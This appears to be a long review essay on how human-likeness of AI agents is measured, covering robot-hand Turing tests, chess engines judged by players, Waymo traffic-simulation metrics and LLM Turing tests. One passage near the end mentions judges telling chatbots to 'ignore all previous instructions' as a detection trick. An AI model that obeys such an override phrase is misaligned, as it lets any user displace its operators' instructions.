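The person leads the agent by 20 points when the two are compared directly, but by only three in the ranking, because six of the seven opponents have nothing to do with the difference between them. The real opponents were more varied, but a small gap in the ranking is equally weak evidence that viewers couldn't tell the agent from a person.

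Win rates also depend on which other participants are included. If every pair is compared equally often, win rates must average 50%, so an agent's rate falls when stronger opponents replace weaker ones. The 2026 ranking dropped the four agents without MAQ and added three with HiMAQ. MAQ+RLPD's win rate fell from 71% to 48%, while its pass rate hardly changed. HiMAQ+RLPD's 54% win rate therefore doesn't mean that it looks less human than MAQ+RLPD did in 2025. It also doesn't mean that HiMAQ+RLPD passes as human more than half the time, since its pass rate was 43%.

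### When viewers take people for machines

Every time an agent passes this kind of Turing test, the viewer has mistaken a human demonstration for a machine's. In 2026, one viewer rejected a recording in which a person carrying the ball overshot the target and corrected twice. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* attributes the overshoot to the remote control of the hand, because the person could see the ball but couldn't feel it. Rajeswaran and colleagues also added random movements of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the joints at every time step to help agents learn from the data. So the human recordings are probably jerkier than ordinary hand movements, and an agent that smooths them out could look more human than the originals.

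The pen task has a more serious problem, because its "human" recordings may not show a person. Rajeswaran and colleagues write that they used demonstrations from a program trained by reinforcement learning, since people found the task hard without a sense of touch. *D4RL* (2020), the dataset collection used in both studies, cites their work as the source of its human recordings. But the Farama Foundation, which distributes a version of the data, describes the pen recordings as 25 human demonstrations. Unless someone later replaced the original recordings with human ones, viewers were trying to tell one program from another.

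That would explain why the pen was the hardest task to judge in both studies. In the 2025 study, six viewers ranked MAQ+IQL as the most human-like, five chose RLPD and only two chose the supposed human. In the 2026 study, the best agents passed almost half the time on the pen. If HiMAQ+RLPD's pass rate on the pen was 50%, its average on the three tasks with real human recordings was about 41%.

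## Chess players guessing whether the opponent is an engine

Chess players can judge an engine by playing whole games against it, whereas viewers of the robot hands could only watch. Researchers have also measured how well some of the same engines predict human moves. If better move matching made an engine more convincing, players should more often mistake the engines with higher prediction scores for humans.

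### The Delft experiment

Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, asked 24 players at Delft University of Technology to work out whether they were facing a person or an engine. Each player had eight games of blitz, with five minutes per side and no extra time for moves. They met each of four opponents twice:

- the experimenter, rated about 1136 on Lichess' blitz scale
- the Maia network trained on players rated 1100
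- Stockfish 16 at level 4 of 20, where it sometimes plays a lower-ranked move on purpose
- Stockfish 16 at full strength, far above any human

The players' average rating was 1564 on the same scale. They always played White and started at move ten, from quiet, balanced positions that a top player had reached. Before the games, they had named timing as one way to recognise an engine, since a program may answer instantly where a person would stop to think. The experimenter removed this cue by making every opponent's move after about ten seconds. Players thought aloud during the game. Afterwards they said whether they thought the opponent was a human or an engine, and rated its moves from 1 (computer) to 7 (human).

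| Opponent | Called human | Called engine | Share called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 | 15 | 69% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 | 36 | 25% |

The human-likeness ratings showed the same pattern, with players rating both versions of Stockfish as more computer-like than Maia or the person. Players were about equally confident whichever opponent they had faced, though slightly more so about full-strength Stockfish.

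The players called 97 of their 192 opponents human, although only 48 were. Eisma and colleagues had warned them that the proportions might vary, but many players seem to have assumed that about half their opponents were people. Their verdicts were right 60% of the time, while always answering "engine" would have been right 75% of the time. Because the players called too many opponents human, the 69% rate at which they called the engine Maia human means little without the 71% rate for actual humans.

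With 48 verdicts per opponent, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 31-point gap between Maia and weakened Stockfish is well above that margin. The two-point gap between Maia and the person has a margin of about 18 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 points.

### Mistakes that look human or artificial

Players could also describe the moves that had revealed what the opponent was, and Eisma and colleagues used a language model to summarise 124 of these comments. Players recognised full-strength Stockfish by its precision and by moves such as declining an obvious capture. They described weakened Stockfish as cold and calculating but also prone to illogical moves, and they used words like "strange" and "odd" most often about games against it. Maia and the person seemed human because they gave away pieces or missed tactics.

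The same observation could support either verdict. When weakened Stockfish missed a checkmate, some players took it as a sign of an engine and others as a sign of a person. Players who mistook the human opponent for an engine mentioned his simple mistakes. Eisma and colleagues conclude that verdicts depend on what people expect of machines as well as on the moves. The comments support this, but each summary condenses up to 24 of them into one sentence, so the summaries don't show how common each reason was.

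Besides expectations, a likely reason Maia's mistakes were more convincing than Stockfish's is that they resemble the ones people make. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time.

### One weak opponent and no clock

Playing strength could explain much of the result. Players mostly beat the human opponent and Maia. They mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish and, to a lesser extent, to the weakened version, which played slightly above their level. Anyone who answered "human" after winning and "engine" after losing would have produced a similar table without considering style. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that their design makes strength and style hard to separate, and recommend using players, engines and human opponents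 of similar strength.

Strength is probably not the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for the strangeness of weakened Stockfish's moves. If verdicts depended on relative strength, better players should have called both weak opponents human more often. The correlation between a player's rating and a "human" verdict was 0.38 for Maia, as expected, but −0.12 for the person.

Eisma and colleagues explain the first figure differently. They think stronger players are better at recognising human-like moves but don't realise that an engine can play them. If so, stronger players should also have recognised the human opponent more often, but they didn't. With 24 players, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so both figures may be noise.

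The human score of 71% is also an unreliable baseline, because it comes from one man, the Delft experimenter. Humanness ratings varied widely among the human players in BotPrize 2012. If the experimenter's style was unusually machine-like, Maia matched a low standard.

The fixed delay may have lowered that standard further. The experimenter had to spend ten seconds on every move, whether it was an obvious recapture or a difficult decision. At that pace, five minutes last for 30 moves, so an opponent could lose on time in a winning position. A person would normally speed up to avoid this. The delay was the same for all four opponents, but it removed behaviour that might have distinguished the person from Maia.

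### How Allie predicts thinking time and resignation

Move matching doesn't score thinking time or resignation, but Allie predicts both. It has three outputs: a probability for each move, the number of seconds a person would take, and the expected result on a scale from −1 to 1. Its developers trained all three together by minimising, for each move in the records,

loss = −ln p(move played) + (predicted seconds − actual seconds)² + (predicted result − actual result)²

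Allie's list of possible moves includes resignation. In the tests, Allie counts as resigning if resignation is more probable than every legal move and Allie's expected result is below −0.9, an almost certain loss.

Allie wrongly resigns in 0.1% of positions, which adds up to about 4% of games over 40 moves. In most of these games, the person was probably about to lose anyway.

The squared error for time is smallest when the model predicts the average. Suppose that in one kind of position people move after 1 second 80% of the time and after 11 seconds 20% of the time. The best prediction is 3 seconds, even though nobody moves after 3 seconds. A bot that always waits 3 seconds is too slow when the move is obvious, too fast when the move is hard to find, and too regular overall.

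The predicted time also controls how far one version of Allie looks ahead. It runs more passes of tree search where a person would think for longer, averaging 50 passes. In online games, its performance differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 49 points, compared with 80 for a version that always ran 50 passes and 127 for one without search.

Adding search barely changed how often Allie's moves matched those of human players, but against opponents rated 2500, the version with adaptive search performed at 2528, almost 400 points higher than the version without search. A strong player would very likely notice that difference.

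### What Allie's opponents noticed

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports a study in which 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against Maia or one of four versions of Allie. After each game, players could fill in a survey. In it, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. For enjoyment, the figures were 38.6% for Allie and 27.5% for Maia.

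A four-point gap is larger than its margin of error only if several hundred people answered about each bot. The gap in enjoyment is more convincing because far fewer answers would be enough to put it outside its margin of error. All the players knew they were facing a bot, so the survey measures how human-like it seemed and can't show whether they would have recognised it as a bot.

Players gave conflicting accounts of when Allie resigns. One rated 1640 wrote that it gave up exactly when a person would, and seemed to get "demotivated" as it fell behind. Another, rated 1940, never got it to resign. A third, rated 2038, expected it to resign at the end of the game, but it didn't. All three played the version without search.

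The player rated 2038 also complained that in both games they won, Allie gave away a piece for no visible reason, in what looked like a bad sacrifice rather than an oversight. A player rated 1139 was more positive about the version of Allie that always plays its most probable move, and found it more believable than weakened Stockfish, which might give away its queen for nothing.

Several complaints were about endgames. A player rated 1998 thought that Allie, like Maia, didn't know what to do in them. The player also found it odd that Allie spent a few seconds on a capture that a person would have planned in advance and played immediately. Waiting for an average time could easily produce such a pause. A player rated 912 noticed that the bot collected pawns and went for a second queen when a person would have headed straight for checkmate.

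Many players mentioned late-game blunders, but Allie's move-matching accuracy rises as games go on and jumps near the end. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* suggests that knowing they faced a bot may have influenced the players. That may be so, but their comments could also be right, because a rare blunder hardly lowers the accuracy and the opponent will remember it.

### LLAMIA and the excerpts of ten half-moves

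*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) introduced LLAMIA, a language model with 14 billion parameters that can consult Leela Chess Zero. LLAMIA receives Leela's assessment both as text listing the best moves and their evaluations and as 32 numerical inputs computed from Leela's internal state. A variant called LLAMIA-Verb receives only the text. On a test set from the original Maia study, LLAMIA matched 53% of human moves and LLAMIA-Verb matched 45%.

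The judges were 12 university chess club players rated at least 1700. They watched replays of five moves by each side, taken from the middle or end of a game, without clock times. Each judge saw ten of 30 excerpts and said which of the two players was the AI. They correctly picked LLAMIA in 39% of trials and the text-only variant in 72%.

When judges identified the text-only variant as an engine, they usually mentioned its style, for example that it never played a dubious move. They couldn't name a cue in 38% of cases for LLAMIA, compared with 5% for the variant.

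S I and colleagues conclude that skilled players can't reliably tell LLAMIA from a human opponent, but the judges in this test watched recordings instead of playing. The recordings also covered only five moves per side, which leaves out most of what Allie's opponents complained about, such as resignation, odd pauses and aimless play over a whole endgame.

### The trials behind the 39%

Twelve judges saw ten excerpts each and gave 120 verdicts, or four per excerpt. Some excerpts showed two people playing each other, and S I and colleagues don't report how many verdicts each system received. One possible split is 36 for LLAMIA, 36 for the text-only variant and 48 for games between people. This split matches all three rates in the paper: 14 of 36 is 39%, 26 of 36 is 72%, and 40 of 48 is the 83% that judges got right when both players were human.

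With 36 verdicts, LLAMIA's rate has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true rate could be from 23% to 55%, and the judges may have been guessing. The 33-point gap between the two versions is better supported, with a margin of about 22 points. However, 36 verdicts would come from only nine excerpts, which contain 45 moves by LLAMIA, so one or two unusual excerpts could change the rate considerably.

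S I and colleagues emphasise that 39% is below chance. But a true rate of 39% would be like a BotPrize rating above the human average. LLAMIA would be better at fooling judges than an engine with a rate of 50%, but it would be less like a person.

Another problem is that judges could answer "Neither" when an excerpt showed two people. If they had that option only for those excerpts, seeing it gave away the answer. If they always had it, random guessing would find the AI in 33% of trials, so 39% would be slightly above chance.

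The same problem affects the test that S I and colleagues used to select judges. Candidates had to get 14 of 20 excerpts right, and in ten of the excerpts both players were human. If "Neither" was an option only for those ten, a candidate who chose it whenever it appeared and guessed the rest would score 75% on average and pass 83% of the time. The accepted judges had a median score of 75%, and 12 of the 14 candidates passed. This doesn't prove that they were guessing, but passing the test may not show that they could recognise engines.

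### A reward based on human moves

S I and colleagues describe training LLAMIA on human moves, although they also write that it "receives no human-move supervision", in contrast to Maia. They used 500,000 positions from Lichess, each paired with the move the person had played. LLAMIA earned a reward of 1 for ranking that move first, 0.5 for second and 0.25 for third. The researchers had first tried rewarding only exact matches, but this gave the model too little to learn from.

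LLAMIA's reward was calculated from people's moves, so its training was still supervised by human moves, although it differed in form from Maia's and used far fewer games. Its human-like play is therefore not evidence that a model can pick up a human style from an engine's internal state alone. The comparison between the two versions is still useful because both had the same reward and data.

### Bot-or-Not

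A public game could collect far more guesses than any of these studies. Maia Chess (2024) announced a website that includes one, Bot-or-Not, in which visitors study a chess game and guess which player was the bot. A post on the forum Hacker News, *Show HN*, describes it as a chess Turing test based on real games between a person and a bot. Neither announcement gives a detection rate, and no results appear to have come out since.

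Even simple totals of correct and incorrect verdicts would be informative. One of the two players is always a bot, so random guessing is right half the time, and 2,400 independent verdicts would reduce the margin of error to two percentage points. The totals would have to be separated by engine and by the players' strength, because people who can spot full-strength Stockfish may not be able to spot Maia.

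### Does better move matching make an engine harder to detect?

Four comparisons have both kinds of score:

| Engines compared | Human moves matched | Judges' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Maia / full-strength Stockfish | 51% / 36% | 69% / 25% called human |
| LLAMIA / text-only variant | 53% / 45% | 61% / 28% not picked as the AI |
| Allie / Maia | 56% / 52% | 29% / 25% strongly agreed it was human-like |
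| LLAMIA / Maia | 53% / 52% | 65% / 72% agreed it played like a human |

The accuracies in the first row are for players rated 1100, with an earlier version of Stockfish searching 15 half-moves ahead. The opinions in the last row come from a survey of the LLAMIA judges, who watched replays and then rated how human "my opponent" was.

Where the gap in move matching was eight points or more, judges also found the more accurate engine clearly more human. In the other two rows, the accuracies are close, and the judges' opinions differ too little to show which engine was more convincing. Large differences in move matching therefore seem to predict which engine judges find more human, but the evidence doesn't show that small ones do.

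Even the large differences may have other causes. Stockfish was also much stronger than Maia, and losing badly is a clue that the opponent is an engine. The two versions of Stockfish may even be evidence against the idea that matching more human moves makes an engine seem more human. By the earlier calculation with the beginner's mistakes, an engine weakened by unrelated errors should match fewer human moves than at full strength, yet players called the weakened version human more often (38% against 25%). That gap has a margin of error of 18 points, so it could be chance.

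Beyond some point, better move matching may also stop making an engine seem more human. The Delft players called Maia human almost as often as they did the person, so a more accurate engine would have had hardly any room to do better. Maia-3's move-matching rate is about five percentage points higher than the original Maia's, but players might well not notice the difference in a test like this. They would be more likely to notice changes in the things Allie's opponents complained about.

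*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* proposes a proper Turing test, in which players don't know whether they face an AI or a person of similar rating. To include those complaints, the test would need whole games with natural thinking times, and more of them than the Delft experiment had. If players called one opponent human 70% of the time and another 60%, a study would need about 350 games against each to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference.

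## Why an agent can pass one test and fail another

Large gaps in move matching went with clear differences in how human an engine seemed, but in other studies two scores for the same agent disagreed outright. The seven cases differ in what the researchers scored, which people served as the standard, and who did the scoring:

| Case | What researchers scored | Human standard | Scored by | Result |
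|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia models of chess | Whether the most probable move was the person's | Rated players on Lichess | Accuracy formula | 51.6% for Maia, 57.1% for the largest Maia-3 |
| Search tied to human play | The same, plus games won | Lichess players and Go professionals, among others | Accuracy formula, matches between programs | Maia 1900 gained 1.1 points of accuracy and had an 88% win rate against its copy without search |
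| Centaur | Probability given to each choice | Volunteers in psychology experiments | Log loss | 0.44 nats, against 0.56 for cognitive models |
| BotPrize 2012 | Play in a shooting game | Four players in the same matches | Players with a judging gun | 52% "human" tags for the two best bots, 41% for people |
| Navigation agents | Videos of walks to a goal | Recorded players | Viewers comparing two videos | The median judge spotted two older agents 83% of the time and a newer one 50% |
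| Robot hands, 2025 | Hand paths and videos | Recorded demonstrations | Distance formulas, 19 viewers | MAQ+IQL had the best distance score, MAQ+RLPD the best pass rate (39%) |
| Chess opponents at Delft | Whole games of blitz | One man rated about 1136 | 24 players who faced him and the engines | Called human: Maia 69%, the man 71%, full-strength Stockfish 25% |

Maia-3's 57.1% and the BotPrize winners' 52% don't show which agent is more human, because the first is a percentage of moves and the second of opinions. Disagreements between such scores have five main causes.

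### The commonest choice and the full range

An agent that always makes the most common human choice gets the best possible accuracy but an infinite log loss, because it gives zero probability to every other choice people make. Suppose people make the most common choice half the time in each of a game's 40 positions. If their choices are independent, a person makes it all 40 times in about one game in a trillion, while the agent does so in every game. A judge who sees only one game still has little reason to object, because each of the agent's moves is the one people make most often. The agent can therefore pass tests of accuracy and human judgement but fail a comparison between many of its games and many human ones.

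### Single steps and whole episodes

Suppose that in 1% of positions, a chess program makes a move no person would make. This lowers its accuracy at matching human moves by at most one percentage point. But the chance of it playing 40 moves without such a lapse is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so 33% of its 40-move games contain at least one.

In many tasks, errors compound. The training data for imitation learning contains only situations that people encountered. A small error takes the agent slightly outside those situations, where its training is a poorer guide, so its next error is likely to be larger and to take it further out. For example, human drivers who drift towards the kerb steer back, but if the recorded drivers hardly ever drifted that far, the agent has few examples of steering back.

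The harm can grow faster than the length of the episode. Suppose the agent leaves the familiar situations with probability ε at each step and never finds its way back. In an episode of T steps, the expected number of steps it spends off course is

Σ ( 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ), summed over t from 1 to T

which is roughly ε × T² / 2 while ε × T is small. With ε at 1%, the agent spends 7.2 of 40 steps off course, or 25.3 of 80. An agent that recovered immediately from every error would spend 0.4 and 0.8 steps off course. Real agents usually fall somewhere between these extremes.

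Open-loop scoring hides such failures, including the runs in which Centaur didn't react when the odds swapped. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner measurement from traffic simulation, where it ran one motion prediction model, Wayformer, at two planning rates. When Wayformer made a new plan ten times a second, its simulated road users were on average 6.8 metres from where the real ones had been. When it planned twice a second and followed each plan for five steps, the distance fell to 2.5 metres. Over eight seconds, the slower version had to plan from its own earlier output about 16 times, compared with about 80 for the faster one. However, the slower version cannot react for half a second at a time.

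Errors also build up within a run. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, report that their simulated road users leave the road increasingly often. By the eighth second, they do so 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as road users in the recordings.

One remedy is to let the agent make errors during training. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model proposes several plausible next actions and the training program takes the one closest to the recorded path. The model then learns from situations it reached itself. The winning team in the 2023 Waymo challenge was the only one to benefit from training its model in closed loop.

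### The Waymo challenge: likelihood over whole episodes

The challenge combines a likelihood score with closed-loop scoring. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, wants simulated traffic that reacts to its cars as real traffic would. Replaying recorded traffic doesn't achieve this, because a replayed driver never brakes for a car that wasn't in the recording.

Each test scene comes from real traffic and may include cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The simulator receives a map and about one second of movement, then produces 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. It moves everyone ten times a second and feeds the new positions back in as input. The scoring then has four steps:

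1. Measure features of each road user's movement, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, in the 32 simulated futures and in the recording.
2. For each road user and feature, turn the simulated values into a histogram, which gives a probability for every range of values.
3. Look up the probability of the recorded value at each moment, and combine these over time.
4. Take a weighted average over the features, then average over scenes.

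For one feature of one road user over T moments, the third step is

feature score = exp( (1/T) × Σ ln p(recorded value at moment t) )

Suppose a car's recorded speed at four moments falls in ranges that had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 in the simulated futures. The feature score is 0.33. Without the unlikely last moment, it would be 0.5.

The evaluator pools each feature's values over time. A simulated driver who brakes two seconds later than the real one can therefore get the same speed score, as long as both drive at each speed equally often. Montali and colleagues chose this so that a simulator would have to reproduce general behaviour but not its exact timing.

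According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, the current (2025) version of the metrics has ten features. Four describe motion (speed, turning speed and the acceleration of each), and three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision). The other three are leaving the road, distance to the road's edge and, new in 2025, running a red light. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page.

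### Realism and distance to the recorded path

A simpler score would measure how far each simulated road user is from its recorded position. The average displacement error averages this distance over all the simulated futures, and its minimum version, minADE, uses only the future closest to the recording.

Average distance can give a realistic simulator and an unrealistic one the same score. Suppose a road forks, half of all drivers take each branch, and the branches end 20 metres apart. A simulator that takes each branch half the time finishes either 0 or 20 metres from the recorded car, for an average of 10. A simulator that always drives off the road, midway between the branches, also finishes 10 metres away. Minimum distance, which scores only the closest simulated future, would distinguish the two, but it would also give a good score to a simulator that produced one accurate future and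 31 absurd ones.

In 2023 the ranking by realism clearly differed from the ranking by average distance from the recordings. The best entry, MVTE, scored 0.645 for realism and averaged 3.9 metres from the recordings. MTR+++ was much closer, at 2.1 metres, but scored only 0.608. Variety among the predicted futures explains part of such differences. When Wayformer, planning ten times a second, produced 32 varied futures instead of one future repeated 32 times, its realism score rose from 0.338 to 0.421, but its average distance hardly changed.

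The ranking by minADE is much closer to the ranking by realism. Lu and colleagues list both under the 2025 metrics, including results for their own simulator, CNeVA:

| Simulator | Realism | minADE (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps a constant velocity | 0.3985 | 7.51 |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.6988 | 1.88 |
| SceneDiffuser | 0.7030 | 1.77 |
| CNeVA | 0.7145 | 1.80 |
| VBD | 0.7200 | 1.47 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 1.32 |
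| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 | 1.30 |
| Copy of the recorded future | 0.8330 | 0 |

Only CNeVA and SceneDiffuser swap ranks between the two scores. The difference between them is four centimetres, and picking the best of 128 candidates helped CNeVA's realism score. The two scores agree at the top of the ranking. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced SMART-R1, also reports leading results on both.

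The last row is an upper limit that no real simulator can be expected to reach, because it copies what the human drivers did. A simulator that matched human drivers perfectly would spread its futures over everything they might have done, so it would score lower than the copy. The size of the difference is unknown, because Waymo has only one recorded future for each beginning. As with chess moves, the best model could be close to a perfect simulator's score or far below it.

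### Realistic traffic that crashes

A simulator can also score lower on realism by driving more safely than the people recorded. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites an analysis of driving identical to people's except that nobody collided or left the road. That driving scored 0.72, against 0.82 for driving that reproduced the recorded frequency of collisions. Many of the recorded incidents are probably labelling errors, so part of the higher score may come from copying mistakes in the data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) shows a scene in which every simulated future avoids a collision that appears in the recording and receives a lower likelihood as a result.

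The model that best imitates traffic may therefore not drive best. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded driving, with agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves. These agents earned reward for reaching a destination and lost it for colliding or leaving the road. For one version, training also included a penalty for departing from a policy that imitated 30 minutes of human driving, much like the penalty in Jacob and colleagues' search.

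| Agent | Human driving used | Realism | At-fault collisions among replayed human traffic | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-play tied to human driving | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

SMART is the most realistic agent, but it does worse than the tied agent on both kinds of collision. The self-play agents' safety is to be expected, since they had about 63 simulated years of practice and a direct penalty for crashing. Half an hour of human data made the tied agent both more realistic than self-play alone and safer around human traffic. However, that traffic was replayed and couldn't react to the agent, so it is a crude substitute for real drivers.

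### Channels that nobody scores

An agent can behave very oddly in ways that a score doesn't measure. Move matching, for example, doesn't measure Allie's thinking times or resignations. In driving, Cornelisse and colleagues measured each agent's distance from the recorded car both sideways and along the direction of travel. The agent trained by self-play alone was 2.4 metres off sideways but 13.3 metres off along the road. It roughly followed the human route but drove much too fast, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the tied agent. A score based only on the choice of route would have left out most of this error. The penalty reduced the two distances to 1.3 and 5.6 metres.

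The Waymo score includes speed but has other gaps. Simulators report only each road user's position and heading, so a driver who never uses the indicators is not penalised. The official score also covers only some of the road users in a scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds measures of abnormal behaviour for all moving road users.

### Many people and one person

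A policy can match how often a population makes each choice and still behave like none of its members. Suppose half of a game's players always pass obstacles on the left and half always pass on the right. For a player whose habits are unknown, a policy that goes each way half the time has the best possible log loss. But over ten obstacles, every real player keeps to one side, while the policy does so in about one run in 500. An agent could avoid this by using its earlier choices to stay on the same side.

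The Maia models, with their averaged mistakes, are a less extreme case. In a test against one person's moves, the model trained further on that person's games would score well above the general model, but it might well score lower in a test against everyone at the same rating. The one person used as the standard can also be unusual, as the Delft experimenter may have been.

### Judges and the case for direct comparison

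Judges can have mistaken beliefs about human play, as in BotPrize, or misjudge how many machines they will meet, as at Delft. Turing's original game avoids some of this, because the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, give two reasons for preferring this three-party form. The judge can compare the machine directly with a real person, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In their experiments, judges exchanged text messages with both for up to five minutes and then chose the human:

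| Machine | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and it doubled GPT-4.5's rate. Playing a specific character may be more convincing than playing none, but the casual style the instructions set may also have helped, and the researchers had picked these instructions as the best of five in an earlier trial.

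Judges would choose a perfect imitation over a real person half the time. By that standard, LLaMa with a persona was closer to people than GPT-4.5, which judges chose over real people by a wide margin. Even in a direct comparison, though, the result depends on who is judging. LLaMa's 56% is an average across two groups. Psychology students at the researchers' university chose it 45% of the time, and paid online participants chose it 65%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students did better because they could ask each other about campus life.

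Interaction helps judges only if they use it well. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games. They were most accurate when they wrote something strange to see the reaction, or used a known trick such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either.

### What exactly the judges are asked

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* reports very different results for two questions put to the same 15 players. The game was a two-against-two contest to hold a zone on a map, and the players faced three kinds of computer team. In the first, a language model selected one of four learned skills for each member about twice a second. The second followed handwritten rules, and the third used a single policy trained on the whole game.

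Nine of the 15 players (60%) chose the team led by the language model as the most human-like opponent, five chose the single policy and one chose the handwritten rules. But when the players rated each team's human-likeness from 1 to 5, the team led by the language model averaged only 2.8, and no team averaged above the neutral 3.0.

Both results can be true, because asking which agent is most human-like must produce a winner even if none of them is very human-like. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* suggests the ratings were also low because players who know they are facing a machine may never rate it as fully human. That is plausible, but the study had no human opponents to rate, and an average of 2.8 would be excellent if people had averaged the same.

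The 60% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A standard test of the 9–5–1 split against an even one gives a p-value of about 0.04 (the paper reports 0.027), but the value is low mostly because so few players chose the handwritten rules. Nine votes against five is no real evidence that the language model's team seemed more human than the single policy. Skill doesn't explain the order of the votes either, since the single policy got more votes than the handwritten rules but won only 1% of its games against people, compared with 13% for the rules.

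### Which score for which purpose

For prediction, log loss is usually best because it rewards accurate probabilities for everything a person might do. Accuracy is enough if only the top guess matters, as in a chess tutor that warns a student about one likely blunder. Such a tutor should be tested on the student's own games, or at least on those of individual students whose earlier games the model has been given.

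A simulator has to run on its own, so it needs a closed-loop score that compares many of its runs with human behaviour, as the Waymo challenge does. Rare events need separate counts, since an average over thousands of ordinary moments can hide them. The simulator should also produce these events about as often as they happen in real life. Montali and colleagues point out that some real drivers are distracted, and that simulators which remove every collision leave out part of the real range of driving behaviour. Testing a self-driving car only among flawless drivers tells a developer little about how it copes with drivers who make mistakes.

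To test an AI opponent in a game, judges need to play complete games with natural timing, with human opponents of similar strength mixed in. The most human-like AI is the one that judges call human about as often as they call the human players human, and a higher rate is a warning sign. If players will always know that they are facing a machine, as most do on a chess website, their enjoyment of the game matters more than whether they can detect the machine.

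An agent can be recognisably artificial and still be a good partner if people can work with it. The score that matters is the joint result with human partners, such as points in Hanabi or collisions on the road. Recorded partners are an easy first test, but an agent can become too well adapted to them. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some driving agents only among replayed human traffic. These agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of test scenes with replayed traffic, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes where the other drivers were copies of the agent and reacted to it. Human partners also react, so a trial with real people is a better test than recordings.
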